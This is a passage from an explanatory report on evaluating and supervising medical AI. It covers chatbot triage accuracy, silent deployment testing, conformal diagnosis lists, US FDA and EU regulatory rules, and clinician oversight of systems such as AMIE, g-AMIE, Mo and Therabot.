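For comparison, ChatGPT Health undertriaged one of these four cases in the original test's baseline variant, which had no reassuring relative and no obstacle to care. The retest doesn't show that the six other models gave safe advice, though. They gave new answers in each format, so the advice may have changed along with the scoring. In the asthma case without measurements, most answers in every format recommended less urgent care than the emergency department. A physician who audited the retest thought a lower rating was defensible there, so some of the disagreement is between doctors. Advice to be seen the same day also helps only if the patient can find a clinician to see them that day.

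Newer models still differ widely. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three of them on written respiratory questions. Each model gave 150 answers, 50 of them about high-risk cases.

| Model | Undertriage, all answers | Undertriage, high-risk answers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% |
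| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% |

Each model's undertriage rate is much higher among the high-risk cases than overall. A developer who reports the rate across all patients can therefore make a tool look safer than it is for high-risk patients. Readers of a triage study should check which group the percentage refers to.

The tools that chatbots might replace make mistakes too. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, the online symptom checker of England's NHS 111 health line recognised four of five written emergency cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all five. For the fifth, a sudden rise in eye pressure, the checker offered a call with a nurse, who might have corrected the error. Five cases are too few to rank the tools.

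Developers are also trying to combine the two approaches. Becker's Hospital Review describes a chatbot from the University of California San Diego that guides users through 100 medical flowcharts from the American Medical Association. In more than 30,000 simulated conversations, it followed the steps of a flowchart with over 99% accuracy but picked the right flowchart only about 84% of the time, although different flowcharts may often lead to the same advice.

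None of these tests involved people who were ill. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji considers real-world triage the decisive test for patient-facing diagnostic AI, and he thinks human clinicians currently do it better.

### AI that supports a triage nurse

In an emergency department, a nurse usually meets the patient first, takes vital signs and assigns a level of urgency. An AI can estimate the patient's risk from the same information and show it as a suggestion to the nurse, who makes the decision. These tools are often conventional prediction models that produce a risk score, so their results are weak evidence of how a chatbot that questions patients would perform.

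The review *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (2026) covers 27 studies, most of which differed too much to combine. Its main pooled result, an AUC of 0.874, comes from four studies in which models predicted which adults in emergency departments would deteriorate or need critical care. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a patient who became critically ill a higher risk score than one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers estimate that a similar study in a new setting would probably find an AUC between 0.80 and 0.92. Four studies also compared a model directly with conventional triage, and the model's AUC was 0.065 to 0.12 higher.

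A high AUC means that the model ranks patients well, but a hospital also has to choose a threshold, the score at which it acts. A low threshold catches almost every critical illness but raises many false alarms, and raising it reduces the alarms but misses more people. Two hospitals could therefore use the same model with the same AUC and miss very different numbers of emergencies. Many of the studies didn't report performance at a particular threshold, and few tested their model on data from elsewhere.

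The reviewers modeled AI support under assumed thresholds and estimated that, per 10,000 emergency visits, it could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms. If the low ends of the two ranges go together, and the high ends do too, each additional case found would come with three or four extra false alarms. Most hospitals would probably accept that trade-off, but nobody has yet observed these effects in patients.

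Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* describes a study in seven New York hospitals. Over two months, more than 500 emergency nurses predicted at triage whether each arriving patient would be admitted, and the researchers compared their predictions with those of a model trained on more than a million past visits. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, the nurses identified 64.8% of the patients who were later admitted and the model identified 70.8%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's didn't improve on the model alone.

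The model's lead is modest, and hospital admission is a poor measure of urgency. A patient with a severe allergic reaction needs treatment within minutes but may go home the same day, while a frail patient with a minor infection may stay for a week. The result is more useful for planning beds than for deciding who can wait. Levin (2026) also focuses on efficiency, providing a public economic model to estimate what AI decision support at triage is worth to an emergency department. A tool could pay for itself by this measure without catching more emergencies.

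### AI that sorts patients itself

Under autonomous sorting, the AI's output determines where the patient goes or how long they wait unless someone steps in. Someone who gets a chatbot's advice to wait can still go to hospital, but a caller may not know that the clinic's software has put them at the back of the queue.

According to RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS*, parts of the health service in England have begun to introduce AI when patients first make contact, though little is known about how well it works. RAND Europe and the University of Oxford are evaluating it. Brodeur and colleagues mention an earlier example, Babylon Health's symptom checker, which operated autonomously and raised concerns about misdiagnosis.

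Results from the other two uses can't fill this gap, because a study of nurse support measures a system in which the nurse can reject the AI's suggestion, and a chatbot test measures answers to written questions. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* cites one undertriage rate of 8.9% and warns that even a moderately inaccurate system could delay care for critically ill people. If 8.9% were the share of emergencies missed, the AI in the invented example would miss about 1.8 per 1,000 callers, nearly twice as many as the staff. If it were the share of all patients who were undertriaged, that number could be quite different.

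### How to test emergencies safely

A developer can start with written cases, where a missed emergency hurts nobody. It can include as many emergencies as it likes, and 200 would match the number among 10,000 callers in the example. The emergencies should all be different, because 16 variants of one asthma attack mostly measure the same weakness 16 times. The set should include illnesses that are getting worse as well as textbook emergencies, and some cases should have relatives who say it's probably nothing. The retest's researchers also recommend letting the AI ask questions, and answering them from a fixed script, before scoring its advice. This would show whether it asks about the dangerous symptom.

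The next step is silent running, or silent deployment, on every real caller, including those with emergencies, while staff triage them as usual. A team that did this for 10,000 callers in the invented example would encounter 200 emergencies. If the AI and the staff make their mistakes independently, the average result would look like this:

| | AI recognises | AI misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staff recognise | 95 | 95 |
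| Staff miss | 5 | 5 |

The team would learn that the AI misses half of all emergencies, and no patient would have relied on it. The team would also find five emergencies that the AI caught and the staff missed, but only if it checked later hospital visits, admissions and deaths. If it treated the staff's decision as the correct answer, those five would look like false alarms, and the five that both missed would not appear. The same records would show how many people the AI would have sent to hospital unnecessarily. At a false alarm rate of 5%, that would be 490 of the 9,800 callers without an emergency.

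Silent running is awkward in the case of those five patients, because it is hard to defend doing nothing when the team knows the AI has flagged a caller whom staff have told to wait. A separate clinician could review such flags within minutes and call the patient back if necessary. The team would then have to save both original assessments before anyone acts on the flag, so that it can still tell what the AI and the staff would each have done alone.

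A conversational AI is also harder to run silently than a risk score, because it has to talk to someone. The team can give it a transcript of the nurse's call, but this tests its judgement based on the nurse's questions rather than its own. Alternatively, patients can chat with the AI after staff have triaged them, with its recommendation hidden. This works for people who can wait, but someone having a stroke can't delay treatment to chat, so emergencies would again be missing from the silent part of the test, where including them matters most.

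Supervised use can cover part of this gap. The AI questions callers before staff have sorted them, while a nurse watches and assesses them independently. Either can send a caller to emergency care, but only the nurse can decide that a caller can wait. If their errors are independent, both miss an emergency in one in 2,000 calls, compared with one in 1,000 for the staff alone. The benefit shrinks if the nurse starts to rely on the AI. Even at this stage, people with obvious danger signs, such as crushing chest pain or trouble breathing, should reach a person or an ambulance without going through the chat first.

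## Choosing what the AI may say

Once a team has chosen its patients, it has to decide how much the AI may tell them and their doctors. The same system can pass on only a medical history, add a list of possible diagnoses, recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, or act by itself. Each step leaves people with less to decide and fewer chances to catch a mistake.

| Output | Who sees it | Main error it allows | Who can still correct it |
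|---|---|---|---|
| History only | The clinician | A missing or wrong detail | The patient during the chat, the clinician at the visit |
| List of possible diagnoses | The clinician, sometimes the patient | The right diagnosis is absent, or a frightening one is there without good reason | A clinician who examines the patient |
| One recommendation | The clinician, sometimes the patient | A wrong answer with no alternative beside it | A clinician who thinks of the alternative |
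| Action | Possibly nobody until it has taken effect | A wrong prescription, referral or cancelled visit | Anyone who notices in time |

### From a history to an action

An AI's guesses about the diagnosis shape the history it takes. AMIE chooses each question based on the diagnoses it is considering and the information it still lacks. If a system like this attributes the woman's cough to a cold, it may ask about her runny nose and never ask about her calf.

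Brodeur and colleagues found signs of this problem in AMIE's working notes, although their automatic grader was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which AMIE itself ran on for half of the study. In the 55 conversations that ended with the right diagnosis ranked first, AMIE's accuracy improved as it gathered more information. In the others, its diagnoses were about as accurate at the end as at the start, although its confidence had risen. The researchers compare this to premature closure, a doctor's habit of settling on a diagnosis too early. A clinician who receives only the history from such a chat never sees the wrong diagnosis, even though it influenced which questions AMIE asked.

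AMIE's one safeguard at this stage is to summarise the information it has gathered and invite the patient to correct it before it gives its assessment. The patient can fix a wrong detail, but is unlikely to supply a symptom that AMIE did not ask about.

A list of possible diagnoses adds the AI's judgement and leaves the choice to the doctor. If the doctor sees "cold, bronchitis, blood clot in the lung", there is a reason to examine the woman's calf. If the AI makes a single recommendation ("probably a cold"), the doctor has to doubt it and think of the alternative. If the AI cancels the visit, someone has to notice the mistake before the clot harms her.

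Who reads the AI's output matters as much as the form it takes. A single recommendation to a doctor may well be safer than a list that a patient reads alone at home. The Boston study used more than one form, because AMIE went beyond its list and discussed next steps with patients who asked for them. The version of AMIE that Stutz and Harris describe is more restricted and gives patients no individual advice.

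### When a list beats a single answer

AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 55 of 98 cases, and its first seven included the right one in 88. But at least six of those seven are wrong, so someone has to pick the right one.

If the reader always picks one item from the list, then to get more than 55 cases right, they have to choose correctly in more than 62.5% of the 88 cases where the list includes the answer. A reader who does worse than that would be better off copying AMIE's first choice every time. The table gives the same calculation for shorter lists, using counts from Brodeur and colleagues.

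| Length of list | Cases with the right diagnosis on it | How often the reader must then pick correctly to match AMIE's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | – |
| 2 | 68 | 81% |
| 3 | 73 | 75% |
| 4 | 78 | 71% |
| 5 | 83 | 66% |
| 6 | 85 | 65% |
| 7 | 88 | 62.5% |

Longer lists have a lower threshold but are harder to choose from. Someone who picked at random from seven items would get about 13 of the 98 cases right. The threshold is also uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, because it comes from only 88 cases.

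AMIE ranks its list, so a sensible reader would start from the first item and depart from it only with good reason. The first item is correct in 55 cases, and the right diagnosis is further down the list in 33. A reader who wrongly rejects the first item in 10% of the 55 cases loses 5.5 correct answers, and has to find the right diagnosis in at least 17% of the 33 to make up for it. A reader who wrongly rejects it in 30% of the 55 has to find the right diagnosis in at least 50% of the 33. A doctor who can examine the patient has a decent chance of managing this, but a reader who has only the chat probably doesn't.

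We can't tell whether the clinicians in the Boston study passed the threshold, because the team didn't record which item each of them would have picked from AMIE's list. The calculation also leaves out the 10 cases in which the right diagnosis wasn't on the list. A clinician who works out some of those independently doesn't need to choose as well in the other 88.

Doctors don't always have to pick one item from a list of possible diagnoses. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor looking at a photo of a skin condition. Psoriasis may be the more likely diagnosis, but if missing a melanoma would lose valuable time, the doctor may do better to follow up as if it were melanoma. The list is useful here even if the doctor guesses the wrong condition, because it has prompted the right test.

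### Lists with a guaranteed hit rate

A list of fixed length is too long for an obvious case and may be too short for a puzzling one. Conformal prediction varies the length from case to case. The developer chooses how often the list should contain the right answer, say 90% of the time, and the method selects which items to include.

It needs a model that gives each possible diagnosis a probability, and a group of past patients whose diagnoses are known and whom the developer didn't use to train the model. Suppose there are 99 of them. The usual procedure, as Hullman and colleagues describe it, would go like this:

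1. For each past patient, take the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis and subtract it from 1. A high score means the right answer surprised the model.
2. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.92.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a score of 0.92 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 8%.

If the model gives a muscle strain a probability of 88% and no other condition more than 5%, the list has one item. If it gives four conditions 35%, 25%, 15% and 10%, and every other condition less than 8%, the list has four.

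The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the score of her correct diagnosis is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted. In 90 of those places, the score is low enough for the diagnosis to be on the list. If the model's probabilities are inaccurate, the lists get longer or less useful, but they still contain the correct diagnosis 90% of the time.

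This guarantee is about the average across patients, though people often read it as applying to each patient. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers even call the results "personalized". A method can meet the guarantee and still work poorly for the patients for whom a correct diagnosis matters most. Suppose 900 patients have minor complaints and their lists contain the right diagnosis 95% of the time, while 100 have something serious and their lists contain it 45% of the time. Then 855 plus 45 of the 1,000 lists are correct, which is exactly 90%. Some versions of the method give a separate guarantee for each group, but they need more data.

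The promise also fails if new patients differ from the earlier ones. A threshold set on fairly young volunteers with one complaint each may not hold for older patients with several. Changing the model also breaks the promise, so the Boston study would have needed a new threshold when it switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Flash halfway through. With only 99 past patients, the true hit rate of a list meant to reach 90% would typically be off by about three percentage points. Four times as many patients would halve that error.

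This method would not suit AMIE well. Brodeur and colleagues found no link between AMIE's confidence and its accuracy, so the length of a list based on that confidence would be a poor guide to how hard the case was. AMIE's lists also included the correct diagnosis in at most 88 of 98 cases (90%), even when they ran to ten items. Shortening the lists could not raise that number, so a 95% guarantee would require a different way of generating candidate diagnoses.

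The method also counts every missing diagnosis equally, whether it is a cold or a clot in the lung, and more data won't fix this. A developer could address the problem by keeping dangerous conditions on the list at much lower probabilities, but this would mean longer lists and more false alarms.

### Whether people choose better with such lists

The guarantee covers what is on the list but not how the reader uses it. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested how people use such lists in a preregistered randomised trial with 450 participants. Each participant did one of three tasks that need no special training. They identified an object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in a Reddit comment, or the type of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to.

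In each task, a third of the participants got no help, a third saw the model's top three answers, and a third saw a conformal list of varying length. The researchers set up both kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often. The conformal lists were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 items.

People with conformal lists were more accurate than people with fixed lists of three in all three tasks, and more accurate than people without help. They gained most when the list had only one item. In the emotion task, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9% when the lists were longer (2.8 items on average instead of 2.5). The lists didn't consistently make people faster, probably because reading and comparing the options takes time.

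But in two of the three tasks, the model's first answer was more accurate than the people who had its lists. In the emotion task, the model's first answer was right 67.2% of the time, and its top three included the right answer 94.4% of the time. To match the accuracy of the model's first answer, participants with the top three had to choose correctly in about 71% of the cases where the list included the right answer. They were right only 55.4% of the time overall, so they chose correctly in at most about 59% of those cases.

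In the photo task, people beat the model even without help. The difference between the tasks suggests that a list helps most when the reader can see something the model can't use well. This is encouraging for doctors, who can examine the patient.

The trial isn't a close match for a clinic. The participants weren't clinicians, the answer options were fixed, and the lists were unranked, which kept participants from simply choosing the model's top answer. Before relying on conformal lists in a clinic, a developer would want to repeat the comparison with clinicians and real cases, using at least three groups: clinicians with no list, with a list of fixed length, and with a list of varying length. The model's top answer should be scored on the same cases to check whether the clinicians do worse than the model alone.

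### What a list can cost

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to one's first idea. A doctor who reads a list before meeting the patient may spend the visit choosing between the items on it and never consider anything else. AMIE's supervising physicians warned about this in interviews.

In Boston, anchoring would have mattered most in the 10 cases where the right diagnosis was missing from AMIE's list. Suppose clinicians would have got seven of those right without the list but only four with it. They would then need three extra correct diagnoses in the other 88 cases to break even. Nobody knows the real numbers, because the study had no group of clinicians working without AMIE.

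The trial by Cresswell and colleagues gives some indirect evidence. The researchers told participants how often the list of three contained the right answer, but participants chose from it slightly more often than that (97% of the time against 94% in the photo task). With conformal lists, the two rates were closer. People with the model's lists also tended to do worse than people with no help on some kinds of object that the model was bad at recognising, such as bandages and batteries. The researchers hadn't planned this last comparison, so it is only tentative evidence.

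One simple precaution is to let the clinician write down a first impression before opening the AI's list. The Boston workflow made this difficult because clinicians received the history and the list in the same document before meeting the patient. Sending the history first and the list after the examination would give clinicians a chance to think independently, but would lose some of the benefit of preparing for the visit.

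A longer list can also lead to unnecessary testing. If every list in Boston had been full, going from three items to seven would have added 392 items across the 98 patients and 15 more correct diagnoses, or about 26 extra items to consider for each extra correct diagnosis. Most of them wouldn't lead to a test, because a doctor can dismiss many with a question or a quick look. But a doctor who feels obliged to rule out whatever the AI has put in writing may order a scan she otherwise wouldn't have.

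Brodeur and colleagues think AMIE's long lists help explain why evaluators rated its management plans as less cost-effective than the clinicians'. AMIE had less information than the clinicians, so it reasonably kept more possibilities open, which meant more tests. The plans stayed hidden but the lists were visible, and it is unknown whether the lists led to extra tests. A later trial could count the tests that clinicians order with and without the list.

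The third drawback is that the list can alarm patients. If it includes a condition with a probability of 1%, 99 out of 100 patients who read it don't have that condition, and some of them will worry for days. A supervisor in Boston also raised the risk that a chatbot will confirm the fears of patients who are already anxious about their health by treating every fear as serious.

The reports from Boston about patients' anxiety are mixed. Clinicians described the patient whose list included lymphoma, but they also said in interviews that patients who had used AMIE understood their problem better and were less anxious than those who had looked up their symptoms online. Both reports are clinicians' impressions. A team could measure anxiety directly by asking patients a few standard questions before the chat, after it, and on the morning of the visit.

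### When the patient reads the list

A clinician who reads a list of possible diagnoses knows which ones are common, can examine the patient, and can drop any that make no sense. The patient may never hear of those. When the patient reads the list directly, every item affects them immediately, including the wrong ones.

Patients are also less able than doctors to recognise which item on the list fits, and the list is useful only to a reader who can. In the study by Bean and colleagues, the conditions that members of the public chose were barely more accurate than the mixture of right and wrong ones that chatbots gave them. Brodeur and colleagues accept that developers can't rely on patients to oversee an AI. So the same list of seven that helps a doctor can do a patient more harm than good.

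The physician on the call and the visit within five days gave patients in Boston some protection. A product that kept the list but dropped the physician would be a different intervention, even if it displayed identical text.

AMIE presented possible diagnoses tentatively, with disclaimers, for the patient to discuss with a clinician. This wording can make clear to patients that nobody has made a diagnosis yet and give them a reason to keep the appointment, and it may discourage them from treating themselves. It also makes it easier for the doctor to disagree later without seeming to overrule a diagnosis.

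Cautious wording can't add a diagnosis missing from the AI's list or help a patient choose between those on it. "This could possibly be lymphoma" still makes the patient think of lymphoma. If every list carries the same disclaimer, patients also can't tell which lists deserve more doubt. The AI could instead sound more certain when it is more confident, but with AMIE this would mislead people because its confidence had no relationship to its accuracy.

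Tentative wording doesn't turn a decision into a suggestion either. If the AI writes "you might consider waiting a few days" and the woman with the cough stays home, she has still missed the visit. In Boston, 98 of 100 patients went to their appointments. The wording may have helped, but they had booked those visits before the chat and most would have gone anyway. The study didn't compare different wordings.

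For a first test with real patients, there is a good case for giving the list only to the clinician, who can then decide what to pass on. The team won't learn how patients react to the list, but it can study that next, after finding out how often the lists contain something wrong or frightening.

### The American legal test

US law draws a similar line between software that informs a clinician and software that takes over. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be one. A law from 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision-support software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The software has to meet all four criteria:

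1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from lab instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

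The third and fourth criteria come closest to the distinction between a suggestion and a decision. They don't match it exactly, because the legal test also depends on what the software is for and who uses it, not only on what happens if nobody acts. An alarm that warns a nurse of possible sepsis changes nothing until the nurse responds, so it could count as a suggestion, but the FDA still treats the software as a device.

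The agency published its earlier interpretation in 2022, replaced it on 6 January 2026, and reissued the new version with a small correction on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the 2022 text with the 6 January version. The table shows how the main kinds of output are treated, assuming the software meets the other criteria.

| Output for a clinician | 2022 | January 2026 |
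|---|---|---|
| List of options, not urgent | Exempt | Exempt |
| One recommendation | Device | Still fails the third criterion, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Risk score for a disease | Device | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules for some scores, such as long-term heart risk |
| Support for an urgent decision | Device | Device |

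Critics of the 2022 rule complained that it made developers build artificial choice into tools when clinical guidelines pointed to one best option, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the critics included the chairman of the Senate's health committee and argued that the agency was imposing conditions that the law didn't contain. They had a point about lists, because adding implausible options doesn't improve safety, and in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people chose less well from longer lists.

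The FDA announced that it would not enforce its requirements for some single recommendations, though they are still not exempt. It calls this enforcement discretion. Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear why the FDA chose this approach, and point out that the agency remains free to change its mind. They also worry that risk scores and likely diagnoses could harm patients if nobody has validated them properly.

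One of the FDA's new examples, which is very close to what AMIE does, describes software that gives a clinician a differential diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and lab values. The software may present several diagnoses, or just one if the alternatives are "highly improbable", and the clinician has to review and finalise the result. It is difficult to know when the alternatives are improbable, and the guidance gives examples but no numerical threshold. AMIE's first choice was wrong in 43 of 98 cases, and its confidence did not help identify which ones. A developer who wants to use this route should have to show that when the AI gives only one diagnosis, that diagnosis is nearly always right.

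Software for urgent decisions is still outside the exemption, and only the reasoning has changed. The January version relies mainly on the fourth criterion, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the basis for a recommendation. The correction of 29 January deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. The examples at the end of the guidance still list urgent software as failing both the third and fourth criteria, though failing either one is enough to rule out the exemption.

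In the guidance's examples, enforcement discretion can cover software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not software that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours. It can also cover advice on whether a patient with chronic back pain needs a surgeon, but not advice on acute back pain after an accident. An AI that helps a triage nurse spot strokes would therefore be a device, however carefully the nurse checks its output.

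The fourth criterion may be the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends giving clinicians a plain description of how the developer built and validated the software, what data it relied on, and what information about the patient was missing. In one example, software trained on 100,000 cases fails the criterion because the clinician can't see which factors drove the recommendation or whether the training data resemble the clinic's patients. A long printout of a model's reasoning is unlikely to solve this. The FDA also warns against information overload, and Brodeur and colleagues doubt that AMIE's reasoning would improve clinicians' diagnoses.

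A small new feature can also change the software's legal status. AMIE worked from typed text in Boston, which fits the first criterion. If a developer let patients upload a photo of a rash for the AI to analyse, the software would be a device, even if it only gave a doctor a ranked list, because the FDA counts any image that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image.

### Software for patients, and the European rules

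The exemption doesn't cover software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers. The FDA says such software meets the definition of a device, whether it offers a list or a single answer. Developers don't always need approval before selling it, because under other policies the agency doesn't enforce its device requirements for some low-risk software.

A product can contain both kinds of function, and the FDA looks at them separately. If a company sold a system that worked as AMIE did in Boston, the list might qualify for the exemption when shown to the clinician, but it would not if shown to the patient. Showing the list only to the clinician could therefore make a product both safer and easier to bring to market. State licensing and liability are separate issues.

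The European Union has no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions generally falls into at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. An outside body has to assess it before it goes on sale. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause, so turning a single recommendation into a list doesn't by itself exempt a product from regulation.

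The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including most AI medical devices that need such an assessment. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and on 2 December 2027 for other high-risk AI.

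## Supervising the AI and stopping it

Even with carefully chosen patients and cautious outputs, a medical AI will sometimes make a dangerous mistake, and someone has to catch it. A supervisor can read the AI's words before the patient does, at the same time, or afterwards. The timing determines which harms the supervisor can still prevent and affects how much clinician time the study needs.

### A physician on every call

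Live supervision requires a clinician to be present for the whole of every chat. In Boston, the supervisor was always a board-certified internist who had trained for the role and would not be treating the patient. If each call takes 45 minutes, including set-up and debrief, 100 patients need 75 hours of physicians' time. Covering all 1,452 urgent care visits that the clinic scheduled during the study would have taken nearly 1,100 hours. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the method is resource-intensive, but think it can serve as a gold standard for overseeing what an AI shows to patients.

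Much of the trouble came before the chat started. In interviews, supervisors said patients struggled with the study's own usernames and passwords and with microphone and screen-sharing permissions. About 7% of enrolled patients couldn't finish because of device problems, even though the screen-sharing requirement had already excluded anyone who had only a phone.

A developer could avoid screen-sharing by sending a live copy of the chat to the supervisor's own screen. The supervisor would then need another way to reach the patient immediately, such as a phone number that staff check before the chat begins.

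Once a chat began, the supervisors mostly observed. Patients knew that a physician was watching, and Brodeur and colleagues think this probably discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. Such challenges can make a language model's answers less safe, so a test under live supervision may be easier for the AI than ordinary use.

### Approving the output before release

The version of AMIE built for review before release is called g-AMIE, short for "guardrailed AMIE". Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe how it works:

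1. g-AMIE takes the patient's history by text chat. It forms a provisional list of diagnoses, asks further questions to test it, then summarises what it has heard and invites corrections.
2. Before each message goes out, a second component checks it for individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient. If it finds any, it rewrites the message, up to three times.
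3. After the chat, the system drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. The note covers the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and the proposed plan.
4. A physician opens a screen called the clinician cockpit, which shows the transcript, the note and the message side by side.
5. The physician edits whatever needs changing, then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

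The physician can do this hours later, so nobody has to be free at the moment when the patient wants to chat.

The researchers tested the arrangement in a randomised trial with actors and 60 written scenarios. Each scenario was used in three simulated consultations, one with g-AMIE, one with an early-career physician, and one with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians, like g-AMIE, were not allowed to give individual advice. Experienced physicians then reviewed all the notes and messages without knowing who had produced them, and a separate panel of physicians rated the results. A language model scored the diagnoses.

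| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice while taking the history | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

These numbers are a poor guide to how good the clinicians are. The clinicians had no training in this workflow, and most doctors aren't used to taking a history by text while keeping their opinion to themselves. Vedadi and colleagues, who all work for Google's parent company, warn against using the trial to judge the clinicians' skill.

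The reviewers' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Their edits improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 12 scenarios and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 10. This may be partly because g-AMIE's diagnoses started out better and left less to improve. The panel judged the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE cases. In most of the others, it thought the reviewer had not edited the message properly.

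A physician's approval therefore guarantees human control but not a better answer. The ratings may have missed some of the benefit of review, since reviewers also removed invented details and added advice about when to seek urgent care. The reviewers also had no training for the task. One trial with actors can't settle how often reviewers overlook errors.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. This figure compares two separate studies because the g-AMIE trial had no group of physicians consulting on their own. Reviewers found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long.

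### Checking after the patient has read it

Alan, a French health insurer, runs a medical chat service staffed by doctors, and in 2024 it added an AI called Mo. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports on three weeks of its use. A general practitioner (GP) had to rate each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes after Mo sent it. The GP could also hide a message, which meant taking over the conversation, or stop Mo at any point, even while it was writing a reply. After every completed chat, the GP read the whole conversation and contacted the patient.

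Mo sent 1,265 messages. GPs rated 45 of them poor and hid three. The researchers report that the three hidden messages caused no harm. In one of the 298 completed conversations, the GP flagged potentially dangerous inaccuracies. Alan funded the study and employed most of the researchers.

Mo sent about four messages per completed conversation. It typically answered within seconds, and patients typically replied in about a minute, so many conversations would have ended after five or six minutes, before the first rating was due. Some GPs no doubt looked sooner, but the 15-minute rule alone didn't ensure that anyone would see a bad message during the chat. The compulsory contact at the end was probably the more dependable safeguard, because it didn't require the GP to be quick.

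Mo could also escalate a case, meaning hand it to a clinician instead of dealing with it. It classified 640 of 1,566 conversations as outside its scope because they were about insurance or paperwork, or because the patient showed signs of mental distress. Escalation reduces the supervisor's work, but it depends on the AI identifying the cases it shouldn't handle.

Therabot, a chatbot for treating mental health problems, had an even looser time limit. Its developers ran a randomised trial with 210 adults, 106 of whom could use it whenever they liked. According to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, trained staff checked all replies after Therabot sent them and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct Therabot. According to the Center for Technology and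 Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, the safety concerns included suicidal thoughts and the errors included giving medical advice.

Participants who used Therabot sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in total. If Therabot answered each one, staff had to read roughly 2,000 replies for every one they corrected. Accounts differ on who read them. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of such studies, says clinicians did, while MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* reports that one senior researcher, Nicholas Jacobson, monitored every message himself. If he did this alone, messages sent while he slept presumably went unread until he woke.

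Software can cut down the reading by alerting a person only when a conversation looks risky. In the pilot described in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off at least one alert. A clinician reviewed every alert, and none met the threshold for a phone call. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* describes a similar arrangement in which any mention of self-harm required immediate human follow-up. But if the software fails to flag a dangerous conversation, nobody looks at it. A team can estimate how often this happens by having a clinician read a random sample of the unflagged chats.

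Even this much supervision is unusual for mental health chatbots. Most of the studies in the review reported no human monitoring while people were using the chatbot.

### What it takes to stop an AI in time

Putting "the supervisor may stop the AI" in a protocol achieves little unless four things are true:

- someone sees the problem
- they see it early enough to prevent the harm
- they know that it meets the criterion for stopping
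- they have the authority and the means to stop

If each of these four conditions were true 90% of the time, independently of the others, the supervisor would stop only about 66% of the sessions that should be stopped (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A team that wants to improve its supervision should therefore find out which condition fails most often. For example, hiring more supervisors doesn't help if they disagree about what counts as dangerous.

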